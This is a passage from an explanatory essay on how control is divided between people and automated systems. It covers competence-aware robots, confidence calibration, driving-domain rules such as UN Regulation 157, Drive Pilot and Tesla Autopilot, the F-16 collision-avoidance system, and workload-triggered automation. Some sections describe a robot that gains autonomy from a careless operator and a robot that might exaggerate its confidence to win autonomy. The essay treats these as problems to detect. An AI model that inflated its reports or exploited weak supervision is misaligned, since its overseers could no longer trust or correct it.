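They therefore added a way for the robot to find missing information. Suppose people approve half of the robot's requests to open closed doors and refuse the other half. If their responses are consistent, the split suggests they are noticing something the robot ignores. The robot searches its unused sensor data for a feature that explains the difference, and might find that people approve every light door and refuse every heavy one. In a simulated delivery task, the robot correctly identified the features the human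 used. It reached higher levels of autonomy and had lower costs than a robot without this ability.

*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) also reports preliminary tests on a prototype self-driving vehicle, but most of the evidence comes from simulations. The simulations show that the method can learn the preferences of a consistent supervisor, but not how it handles one who approves requests without looking.

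### When people approve out of habit

As Basich and colleagues acknowledge, competence in this sense belongs to the robot and the human together. It depends partly on how capable the human thinks the robot is. If people approve actions because they trust the robot, or out of habit, the system treats that trust or habit as evidence of its own competence.

Suppose a robot arm never drops a dry glass but drops half of the wet ones, and 40 of every 100 glasses are wet. The arm uses no information about wetness, and its planning model predicts that every lift will succeed. An attentive operator refuses all 40 wet glasses. A careless one refuses 5 of every 100 glasses at random.

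Say it costs 1 dollar of the operator's time to answer a request and 50 cents to watch a lift, and that stopping a lift midway costs 3 dollars more than refusing it beforehand. The cost of moving a glass by hand is the same either way, so it can be left out. If each operator would stop the same glasses they now refuse, the arm compares these costs per glass:

- With the attentive operator, asking costs 1 dollar and supervised lifting costs 0.50 + 0.40 × 3 = 1.70 dollars, so the arm keeps asking.
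- With the careless operator, asking still costs 1 dollar but supervised lifting costs only 0.50 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.65 dollars, so the arm asks for permission to stop asking.

The careless operator will probably agree. The arm drops half of the wet glasses whoever the operator is, but it now gets more autonomy with the person who is less likely to stop it.

The search for missing information widens the difference between the operators. If the arm looks for a new feature whenever no single response accounts for more than 90% of the feedback, the attentive operator's 60–40 split will lead it to discover wetness. The careless operator's 95% approval looks consistent, so the arm won't search.

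Records of what happened to the glasses would reveal the problem. On average, the careless operator approves 38 wet lifts in every 100 glasses, and 19 of them end in breakage. The arm needs to record the conditions of each lift and whether the glass survived, using a sensor or a later inspection rather than the operator's approval. It must then use these records to correct its prediction that every lift will succeed. The method by Basich and colleagues doesn't do this, because it assumes the robot already has an accurate model of its task and needs to learn only how people respond.

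*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to this solution. The robot estimates its chance of failure on each stretch of its route and updates the estimate when it fails. Either a person or a separate sensor can report the failure. A person might overlook a collision because they trust the robot, but trust doesn't affect a sensor's reports.

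Outcome records still have a gap, because when an operator refuses or stops a lift, nobody learns whether the arm would have dropped the glass. The company could fill this gap by testing the arm on cheap wet glasses outside working hours.

Human feedback is also valuable because a person may notice black ice that the robot's sensors can't detect. Basich and colleagues consider it an advantage that their system obeys limits without knowing the reasons for them. This suggests that a refusal could reduce the robot's autonomy immediately, while an increase would require both permission and a good record of outcomes.

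### Whether machines know when they will fail

A language model can hand a question over to a human by replying "I don't know". If it gives a guess instead, the user may not realise that the question needed a human.

Suppose two models each fail to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on 60% of those 40, so it gives 24 wrong answers and leaves 16 questions for a human. The second guesses on 5% of them, so it gives 2 wrong answers and leaves 38. The second is much safer if a human is available to answer the questions it declines. But a low guessing rate proves little by itself, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

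Declining to answer is a yes-or-no decision, while routing needs a probability. A calibrated model succeeds on, for example, 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. As with trust, calibration isn't enough. If the machine in the routing example reported its average success rate of 77.5% as its confidence in every case, it would be perfectly calibrated but no help to a router.

Researchers therefore also measure discriminability, or how well the confidence figures separate successes from failures. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. This chance is 50% for the machine that always reports 77.5%. If the machine instead reported its true success rates, 95% on easy cases and 60% on hard ones, the chance would be about 75%.

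In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained a second model to check a robot's predictions of its own success. On a simulated navigation task and a task with a real robot arm, the second model calibrated those predictions as well as two standard methods did. It also had very high discriminability, even when the original predictions had much lower discriminability. Standard calibration methods can't improve discriminability because they adjust the confidence scores without changing how the cases rank.

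A robot may also learn to exaggerate its confidence if reporting high confidence gains it more autonomy and its training rewards it for finishing tasks alone. Israelsen and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit loopholes in the standard it has to meet. They suggest checking its forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A robot arm that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.24 on average if it reports 60%, and 0.33 if it reports 90%. Exaggerating therefore worsens the score, provided someone other than the arm records the results.

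### Unfamiliar situations

Self-assessment is least reliable when the machine meets something new, which is often when it most needs help. The simulated doughnut truck estimates its chances by running simulations in its own model of the world. If the model leaves out ice, the truck won't skid in any of them, and running 10,000 simulations instead of 100 will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Looking up past experience has a similar weakness, because even the closest past runs may be very different from the current one. A neural network may also classify an image with high confidence when it is unlike any in its training data.

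Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. Their framework offers some protection, since a low rating for the truck's model of the world casts doubt on a high rating for the likely outcome. Conlon and colleagues' surprise index can also reveal that the model is wrong once the truck starts to skid, but by then it may be too late. Some problems also produce no unexpected readings beforehand. For example, if a camera can't detect that a glass is wet, its images look normal until the glass slips.

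One way around this is to train a separate check, using information the machine doesn't normally have. Rabiee and colleagues' robot estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras. During training, a depth camera provided the true distances, and a neural network learned what the scene looks like when the robot's estimates are wrong. The robot can then use this network in a new place without the depth camera.

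The robot also has to predict which of these errors will lead to a crash or another failure. Serious failures are too rare for it to learn this directly from raw images, but errors in judging distance are common. Rabiee and colleagues therefore trained the error detector first, then trained a second model to predict failures from the parts of the image that the detector had flagged, which takes far fewer examples of failure. The detector also doesn't depend on location, so the robot can recognise a troublesome surface in a building it has never visited. In their experiments, the robot had over 80% fewer navigation failures than it did with earlier competence-aware methods, which had to learn from failures in each new place.

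A separate error detector can also fail on unfamiliar input. If neither the robot nor the detector has encountered clear glass in training, the robot may misjudge the distance to a glass door and the detector may miss the mistake. Training the two on different data makes them less likely to fail together. A designer can also have the robot hand over control whenever the scene looks too different from anything in the detector's training data, but this will cause some unnecessary handovers and works only if the robot's sensors pick up the difference.

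## Setting control by the situation and the stakes

A machine may not detect when it can't handle a situation, so designers can set in advance the conditions under which it may work. They might let a robot arm lift glasses by itself only in a well-lit room, from a dry table, with no children nearby. Carmakers, who have taken this approach furthest, call the permitted conditions a system's operational design domain.

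### What a domain contains

The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly supervise it. At Level 3, the driver may look away while the system drives within its domain, but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no driver within its domain.

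BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), quoting the standard, lists what a domain can cover: weather, place, time of day, and features the road must have or lack. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One system drives only on access-controlled freeways in slow traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction work. The other drives only within a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

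According to guidance from the University of York, a developer then has to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely in the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and reaches a safe state when they don't, for example by handing control back to the driver. A developer who can't show this may have to narrow the conditions.

A nervous driver and a complacent one get the same system on the same road, so the gap between Ana's robot arm and Ben's would not arise. Trust still affects whether people use the system, because a driver who distrusts it can leave it off, but trusting it doesn't make it available in a snowstorm.

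### How a car checks its conditions

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) shows how this works in detail. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane for long periods without any input from the driver. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The system may become active only if the driver deliberately switches it on and all of these conditions hold:

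- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened.
- The driver is available to take over, which the car judges from signs such as blinking and head movement.
- Nothing has failed that affects safe operation.
- The device that records who was in control is working.
- The weather and the road allow the system to operate.
- The system has passed its self-check.
- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists, and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

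A switch in the buckle can check the seat belt, but the weather is harder. The car has to detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and compensate, for instance by slowing down, handing over or refusing to start. The manufacturer must also declare how far ahead the car can detect things, and this distance limits its top speed. The minimum distances assume that the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared:

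| Top speed | Minimum detection range | Time to cover that range | Distance covered in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 2.8 s | 167 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 3.2 s | 278 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 4.2 s | 361 m |

If any of the conditions stops holding, the car must normally ask the driver at once to take over. It keeps driving while it waits and must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first request. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, changing lanes first if it can and a safer place is available. The driver then can't use the system again until they restart the engine. When the car knows about something in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to be able to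 stop before getting there.

The driver's ten seconds to respond are for problems that can wait. As the table shows, a car with the minimum detection range would reach a stationary obstacle about three or four seconds after detecting it, so the car has to brake by itself. The regulation requires it to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any operating speed.

The regulation also sets a standard for how safely the car must drive. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual car. As guidance, it includes a model of such a driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels 19 metres before braking begins. If the model driver could have avoided a collision, it counts as preventable and the automated car should avoid it too.

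So regulators do compare p_M with p_H, but only once, before the car goes on sale. For p_H they assume a careful driver who is watching the road, although the driver who has to take over may have been reading a newspaper for half an hour.

### Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system approved under these rules. Its first German version worked only in heavy traffic at up to 60 km/h. In December 2024, German authorities approved a version for up to 95 km/h, which drivers could use "under certain conditions" on the whole 13,191-kilometre Autobahn network, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024). Drivers could legally watch television while it was active.

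According to TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024), the car could drive itself only in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle, and only when the outside temperature was above 4 degrees Celsius. If the car detected roadworks or missing lane markings, it sounded an alarm, then stopped if the driver did not react. TÜV Rheinland, which carried out the approval tests, sent the regulator a report of almost 150 pages on this one update.

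The limits were tighter in the United States. California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, allowed Drive Pilot only on highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Its 2023 permit excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. A notice from Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) describes a later software update that made the system available in more situations, including certain construction zones.

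Mercedes has put Drive Pilot on hold. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the company left it out of the 2026 S-Class facelift. A company spokesman said that the system offered customers little benefit and that a better one would follow in two or three years. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes also cited the difficulty of certifying such a system state by state, and is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

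Setting control by the situation has a drawback. If the car may drive itself only in slow daytime traffic on some highways, it saves the driver little time. In the expected-cost comparison, the driver still incurs w on every other road, including any where the car would have driven well.

Mercedes is meanwhile selling supervised systems with fewer restrictions. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes one that will steer, overtake and change lanes on approved highways at up to 85 mph. That is more than twice the US limit for Drive Pilot, although Drive Pilot had to meet a higher standard. The new system can go faster because it relies on a driver who is watching the road.

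### When the driver is the only gate

Tesla's Autopilot is a supervised system that relies too heavily on its driver. It is a Level 2 system, so drivers have to pay attention at all times (The Star, *Mercedes-Benz beats Tesla for California's approval of automated driving tech*, 2023). Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering function on limited-access highways, but for years the software let them switch it on elsewhere too.

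In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. Autopilot wasn't meant for highways like this one, where traffic could cross at junctions. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot had been steering for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the car driver for relying too much on the automation, and said Autopilot's design had contributed by allowing such use. The board can't make rules, but in 2017 it recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for.

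A very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Florida in March 2019. This driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier, again on a highway with crossing traffic. The board's 2020 report listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system among the contributing factors. Tesla maintained that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where conditions are suitable.

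That position makes the decision depend on the driver's trust. Software did not have to estimate that trust, because drivers who trusted Autopilot could switch it on. They could also come to trust it on motorways, where it worked well, and then still trust it on a road where a truck might pull out in front of them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, also investigated Autopilot. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks on drivers who used the steering function away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose access to the steering function, but the update did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was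 designed for.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, partly because crashes had continued after the update. These counts can't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, since that would require comparable figures for the miles driven with and without it. An attentive driver might be safer with Autopilot on some roads outside its domain. The two Florida crashes are better evidence that written instructions did not keep drivers within the domain.

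International regulators now distinguish driver assistance from automation. Under UN Regulation 171, as EUR-Lex publishes it, driver assistance supports the driver without replacing them. Only an automated system may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can manage every situation reasonably expected in its domain. UN delegates amended the regulation again in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

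At the same session, they approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems. These require a car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are not yet in force. Countries have six months to object under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do.

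### Where a domain gate fails

A domain consists of broad categories, and the danger varies within them. Drive Pilot would not start at 3 degrees on a dry road, but its temperature rule would not keep it from starting at 5 degrees on a bridge still icy from the night before. Narrower categories would reduce this problem, but each would need its own tests. Routing can weigh many features of a case together, whereas a domain gate checks a few against fixed limits.

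Rare events also happen inside the domain. Someone whose car has broken down, for example, may be walking on a motorway that bans pedestrians. When the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses its path, if nothing blocks its view. At higher speeds, it requires only strategies that reduce the chance of a collision. For a car coming the wrong way, it requires only strategies to reduce the effects. A system can therefore face events within its domain that nobody expects it to handle reliably.

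A gate also works only if the sensors can detect the condition it depends on. Under Regulation 157, a car that can't brake at 5 metres per second squared, for example on a slippery road, must lower its top speed to match its actual braking ability. But the car may not be able to detect how slippery the road is until it brakes, which is the same problem as with the robot arm and the wet glass.

The most basic problem is showing that the system is safe in its domain, because deaths are too rare for road tests to settle the question quickly. Suppose careful drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average for all driving. To be 95% confident that an automated car does no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars driving at 40 mph for eight hours a day would take more than two and a half years to cover that distance, and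 a software update in that time could make the evidence out of date.

Regulators therefore combine several kinds of evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal that would require simulations, track tests, road tests, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after the cars go on sale. Simulations can cover millions of miles overnight but, like the doughnut truck's, they can't reveal dangers missing from their model of the world. Monitoring can reveal those dangers, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

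Despite these weaknesses, a domain gate does well on two of the tests for a signal. The car can usually check its conditions before it has to act, and using the signal doesn't corrupt it, because the car's driving doesn't change the weather. The gate's main weakness is that it tracks competence only on average. A designer could combine it with self-assessment, so that the car drives itself only within the domain and still hands over control there when it estimates that its chance of success is low.

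### What high stakes change

The situation and the stakes are separate questions. The same arm on the same dry table might be lifting a 5-dollar tumbler or a 5,000-dollar vase. Multiplying both sides of the earlier inequality by c, the cost of an error, shows what difference this makes. The machine should act if

c(p_H − p_M) < w

The left side is the expected extra loss from the machine's errors. The table gives this loss for the arm and operator in the wine glass example, and for a second pair in which the arm is better. The operator's time again costs 2 dollars.

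| Value of object | Operator is better (98% against 90%) | Arm is better (98% against 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | 0.40: arm acts | −0.15: arm acts |
| 50 dollars | 4.00: operator acts | −1.50: arm acts |
| 5,000 dollars | 400: operator acts | −150: arm acts |

With the vase, the 2 dollars hardly matter, and the better performer should act. In the last column the arm performs better, so a rule that always gave valuable objects to a human would lose an average of 152 dollars each time the object was the vase.

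The intuition that important decisions should go to people still has some basis. A company may have tested its arm on thousands of tumblers and hardly any vases, so its estimate of p_M is least certain for the objects that are most expensive to break. If the estimate is 3 percentage points too high, the mistake costs at most 15 cents with a tumbler but could cost 150 dollars with a vase. High stakes are therefore a reason to spend more on testing before relying on either party. But uncertainty about the machine does not show that the human is better, and the human may have handled just as few vases.

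Using the inequality also means assuming that an error is equally harmful whether the human or the machine makes it. A person who feels a vase slipping might catch it, while a robot arm might not. A software fault can affect every machine that runs the software on the same day, whereas a thousand drivers are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. A designer can allow for this by giving the machine's errors more weight than the human's, but should have evidence for the difference.

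### Irreversible harm

A reversible error costs only as much as undoing it, plus any harm done in the meantime. Suppose a robot arm sorting glassware makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, and asking for approval costs a dollar of the operator's time and catches half of the errors. Moving a glass back from the wrong cupboard costs a dollar, but a 1,000-dollar heirloom put in the crusher is lost. Asking therefore prevents an average loss of half a cent per glass for the cupboard and 5 dollars per glass for the crusher, so the arm should ask only before using the crusher.

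In this example, irreversibility justifies a check, but it doesn't require the operator to take over the sorting. The value of the check depends on how many errors it catches. The careless operator in the earlier example, who refused glasses at random, would catch very few. A second machine with different sensors might catch more, but both would have to be tested to find out.

Waiting is often the best response to a possible irreversible error, which is why an automated car that can't continue slows down and stops. But stopping is not always safe, and doing nothing can itself be the irreversible error, as when an aircraft is diving towards a mountain and can't stop to give its pilot time to think.

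### Taking control at the last moment

The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. Pilots can fly into the ground because they are disoriented, focused on a target, or unconscious from a hard turn. A warning may help in the first two cases but not the third.

The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started an automatic recovery now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. As long as the recovery would clear the ground with some margin, the system does not intervene. When that margin is about to disappear, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

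Its designers required the system to do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and avoid collisions, in that order of priority. Although the system's purpose is to prevent collisions, they ranked this below staying out of the way because fighter pilots often fly low and steeply on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers counted a recovery as a nuisance if it began before an attentive pilot would have pulled up, so they set the trigger later than that. The late trigger leaves little room for an error in the map or the predicted path.

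In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The system pulled it out, and the student regained consciousness and flew home. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Some of them might have recovered without it, but that is very unlikely for the student, who was unconscious.

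In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots about the system. The pilots generally trusted it, partly because it had saved lives, but kept some healthy scepticism. Less reassuringly, the researchers thought that the cockpit cue showing that a recovery is approaching could change how pilots flew.

Here, pilots' trust was largely a result of the system's good performance and did not control the system. A version that protected pilots only once they trusted it would have left the sceptics unprotected. Measuring trust could not have helped the student in Arizona, who was unconscious. The designers took pilots' attitudes into account by avoiding needless recoveries, not by giving distrustful pilots less protection.

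### Machine-initiated control in emergencies

In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability theory to argue that a machine should sometimes take control without waiting for an instruction. Their argument applies when the human fails to do what the situation requires, or does something dangerous, and there is too little time to correct it. It challenges a common principle in aviation that the human must always have final authority.

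A simplified version shows why timing matters so much. Let q be the probability that the human is not going to act in time. If so, the emergency ends safely with probability s_M if the machine takes over, and with probability s_W if it only gives a warning. A crash costs c, and a needless takeover costs n. Taking over is better than warning if

q(s_M − s_W)c > (1 − q)n

Suppose a crash is a loss of 1,000 units, a needless takeover is a loss of 10, and an automatic recovery works 99% of the time. Five seconds before the last chance to recover, almost every pilot is still in control, so q might be 0.1%. A warning would rescue 80% of the pilots who are not in control. The left side is 0.001 × 0.19 × 1,000 = 0.19 and the right side is about 10, so the machine should only warn. At the last moment, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so q might be 90%, and a warning would rescue only 10%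 of the pilots who are not in control. The left side is 0.9 × 0.89 × 1,000 = 801 and the right side is 1, so the machine should take over.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern explains the fighter's trigger. While recovery is still possible, waiting gives the pilot a chance to show that they are in control. When recovery is about to become impossible, p_H has fallen almost to zero, and the stakes inequality favours the machine however high c is. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray's situation-adaptive automation is based on the same idea.

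Letting a machine take control in an emergency works only if the machine identifies emergencies correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. This contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The formula puts the loss from a needless takeover at 10 units, but in these cases there was no emergency to correct and the aircraft was lost. Before a machine is allowed to take control from a person, there should be very strong evidence that it can recognise when to do so, including when a sensor fails.

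Regulation 157 already gives cars some of this authority. According to its introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but its detailed rules contain exceptions. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger of a collision has passed. It may also reduce or ignore the driver's steering, braking or acceleration if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This could save a driver who wakes suddenly and steers towards the next lane. But if the driver is swerving to avoid something that the sensors have missed, the system could keep the car on course to hit it.

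## Setting control by the operator's workload and fatigue

The F-16's recovery system uses the aircraft's path and does not measure the pilot's state. Other systems monitor the operator and take over some of the work when the readings suggest that the person is overloaded or too tired.

These readings show whether the human can do the job now. In the expected-cost comparison, they help estimate p_H, the human's chance of success, and w, the cost of the human's time, which rises when the operator is already behind on other tasks. They give no information about p_M, the machine's chance of success.

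A rested operator should move the 50-dollar wine glass by hand, at an expected cost of 3 dollars against 5 for the arm. If several alarms go off elsewhere, the operator's success rate falls from 98% to 94% and stepping in costs 4 dollars instead of 2. The expected cost of moving the glass by hand is then 0.06 × 50 + 4 = 7 dollars, so the arm should act. But if the glass is wet and the arm drops half of all wet glasses, letting it act has an expected cost of 25 dollars, so even the overloaded operator should take over, although the workload reading is the same.

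### From a heartbeat to a handover

A workload-triggered system uses sensors to record signals such as the operator's heart rate, breathing, eye movements or brain activity. It may also track the work itself, for instance how late the operator responds. A classifier trained on recordings from easy and hard periods estimates whether the operator is overloaded. If so, the system applies a rule that moves one of the operator's tasks to the machine. It keeps measuring and hands the task back when the load falls.

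Even a fairly good classifier can trigger many needless handovers. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10% of the time, and the classifier detects 80% of the overloaded moments but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 100 checks, it would trigger about 17 handovers, 9 of them unnecessary. Afergan (2014) describes two precautions in a system for planning drone routes. The system adapts only when the classifier is highly confident, and it changes only those parts of the display that the operator has no reason to watch. However, a stricter confidence threshold also misses more of the moments when the operator needs help.

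### Help at the right moment

Help may improve performance whenever it comes, so an experiment on whether timing matters has to include help at the wrong times. Wilson and Russell ran such an experiment in 2007 with operators of a simulated drone. A neural network classified each operator's workload as high or low in real time from physiological readings. Operators did significantly better when aid arrived while their workload was high than with no aid, and also better than when aid arrived at random. The gain was larger when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered the aid separately for each operator instead of using the group's average.

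The random condition makes this much more convincing than a comparison with no aid. It shows that the readings contained useful information about when to help, but not what would happen if the aid were bad at the task.

In another experiment, people supervised several unmanned vehicles, and automation turned on when an operator's accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold. Fixed and adaptive automation both beat manual control, but adaptive automation improved accuracy at noticing changes and reduced workload more than fixed automation did.

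*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation. On average, adaptive automation improved task performance (g = 0.35) and measures related to safety (0.30), reduced workload (0.50) and raised trust (0.40). An effect of 0.35 would mean that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64% of people without it. The effects were strongest for triggers based on the operator's state, and weakest and least consistent for triggers based on falling performance.

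The direction of these results agrees with the drone experiments, but a designer shouldn't rely on the size of the effects. The paper doesn't identify the 35 studies it combined, report how much their results varied, or give numbers for the comparison between triggers. Its confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which is odd for three different outcomes. It also includes systems in which the operator changes the level of automation, and some of its comparisons are with manual control, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation at all.

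### An agent that learns from the body

*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple workload trigger with software that learned when to help. Nineteen people did four computer tasks at once: tracking a target with a joystick, watching gauges and lights, keeping fuel tanks within limits, and answering radio commands. The workload changed every seven and a half minutes.

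The rule-based agent stepped in when it estimated that the person was overloaded, and took over the task furthest from the one they were working on. A second agent had learned a policy from recordings of nine earlier participants, using information about the tasks as well as physiological readings. A third started from the same policy and kept adjusting it during the session.

| | Rule-based | Learned | Learned and adjusting |
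|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (pixels) | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Failures with gauges and lights | 19.5% | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Failures with fuel tanks | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Failures with radio commands | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |
| Trust during the session (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| "I can rely on the AI", afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.66 | 4.00 |
| Workload, rated afterwards (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |

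No agent was best at everything. Trust ratings don't identify a best agent either, because the ranking depended on when and how the researchers asked. People trusted the learned agent most during the session, but afterwards they rated the adjusting agent highest on most of the trust questionnaire, even though it was the most tiring to work with. The three agents scored almost the same on the statement "I trust the AI".

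Everyone used the rule-based agent, but each person used only one of the other two, so the groups for those two were small. The averages imply nine people in one and ten in the other. Every agent adapted, so the experiment can't show whether adapting is better than a fixed division of work.

An estimate that Singh and colleagues made beforehand from the earlier recordings may be more instructive. It compared how well an agent would do with different kinds of information. An agent that knew only the estimated workload scored slightly below one that acted at random. Task information alone did better, and adding physiological readings helped a little more. The scores are estimates, and the best and worst differed by only about 2.4%, but the result makes sense because an agent can't work out which of four tasks to take just from knowing that the operator is overloaded.

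### How workload compares with trust

Neither workload nor trust tracks whether the operator or the machine would do better, but workload is easier to check. If a classifier labels the operator overloaded but the results show the operator still getting 98% of cases right, the reading is a poor guide to p_H. Checking a trust reading this way requires knowing the machine's success rate.

Workload is also easier to measure during the task, since a sensor can take a reading every second without the operator having to answer questions. But the readings are hard to interpret because resting heart rate differs between people, and one person's readings can change from day to day with sleep, coffee or sensor placement. A classifier may therefore need recalibrating from one day to the next, and Wilson and Russell's results suggest that fitting the system to the individual is worth the effort.

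Acting on a workload reading changes the workload, though the effect differs from that of acting on trust. When the machine takes a task, the operator's workload really does fall, so the new reading is accurate. But the lower reading may lead the system to return the task, which raises the workload again. Suppose the system takes a task when the load exceeds 70, and that task accounts for 20 points. An operator at 75 drops to 55, gets the task back, returns to 75 and loses it again. If the system waits until the load is below 45 before returning the task, the load rises to less than 65 and the switching stops.

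Too much relief can leave operators bored, as Fitts and colleagues predicted of people who only watch. Johnson mentions participants who felt this way when the automation did most of the work. A low workload reading can therefore mean that the operator has capacity to spare or that they have stopped paying attention. Long-term effects on skill are largely unknown, because only two of Johnson's studies tested people without the automation afterwards. One of them found a slight decline.

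Operators may also resent what triggers the automation. Johnson cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which automation that turned on when performance dropped sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, compared with automation triggered by events or chosen by the operator. An operator who has just made a small mistake may feel punished by losing the task. Another objection to physiological monitoring is that an employer could use the same heart readings to judge who copes badly with stress.

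### Drowsy drivers

Millions of ordinary cars use this kind of signal to detect drowsy drivers. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, Volvo introduced the first system in a production car, which used a forward-facing camera to track changes in the car's position in its lane. Many later systems rely mainly on steering, because a drowsy driver makes fewer small corrections and more large, sudden ones.

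EU law requires such systems, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets their requirements. The system switches on above 70 km/h and must warn the driver when their sleepiness reaches level 8 on a nine-point scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". It must work without biometric data such as facial recognition. Drivers may silence the warnings, but they normally return the next time the car starts.

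The accuracy standard is low. A manufacturer can pass by testing at least ten people and showing that the system detects, on average, more than 40% of their drowsy episodes, or 35% on an open road. The test also sets no numerical limit on false alarms. The European Commission explains that the measurement is indirect and the technology is still relatively immature.

That may be good enough for a warning, because the driver stays in control whether the system is right or wrong. It would be a weak basis for giving control to the car, which none of these rules does.

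The rules are spreading anyway. In March 2026, UN delegates voted 35 to 0 to adopt a drowsiness regulation based on the EU's (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*). Since 7 July 2026, new cars and vans in the EU have also had to warn distracted drivers (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). These systems track the driver's eyes with a camera, which some people see as spying (Reason, *European cars are spying on their drivers*, 2026).

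Some carmakers go beyond warnings, and the safety-rating programme Euro NCAP (2022) scores cars on how they both warn and intervene when a driver is drowsy, asleep or unresponsive. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, note that a slight alert may be enough if the car detects inattention early, but if the driver doesn't respond, the car is left with emergency braking. They propose a method for checking, at the design stage, whether what a system can detect about the human and what it can do by itself are together enough to guarantee safety. If they aren't, the designer has to improve one or the other. So far they have tested the method only with a simulated driver.

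Setting control by the operator's fatigue can go wrong when a designer ignores the machine's limits. In September 2025, some Tesla cars displayed the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (MobileSyrup, 2025). FSD, or Full Self-Driving, steers and brakes by itself but needed an alert driver to supervise it. Tesla was therefore encouraging people who were too sleepy to drive to supervise FSD instead, which also required them to be awake but gave them less to keep them awake.

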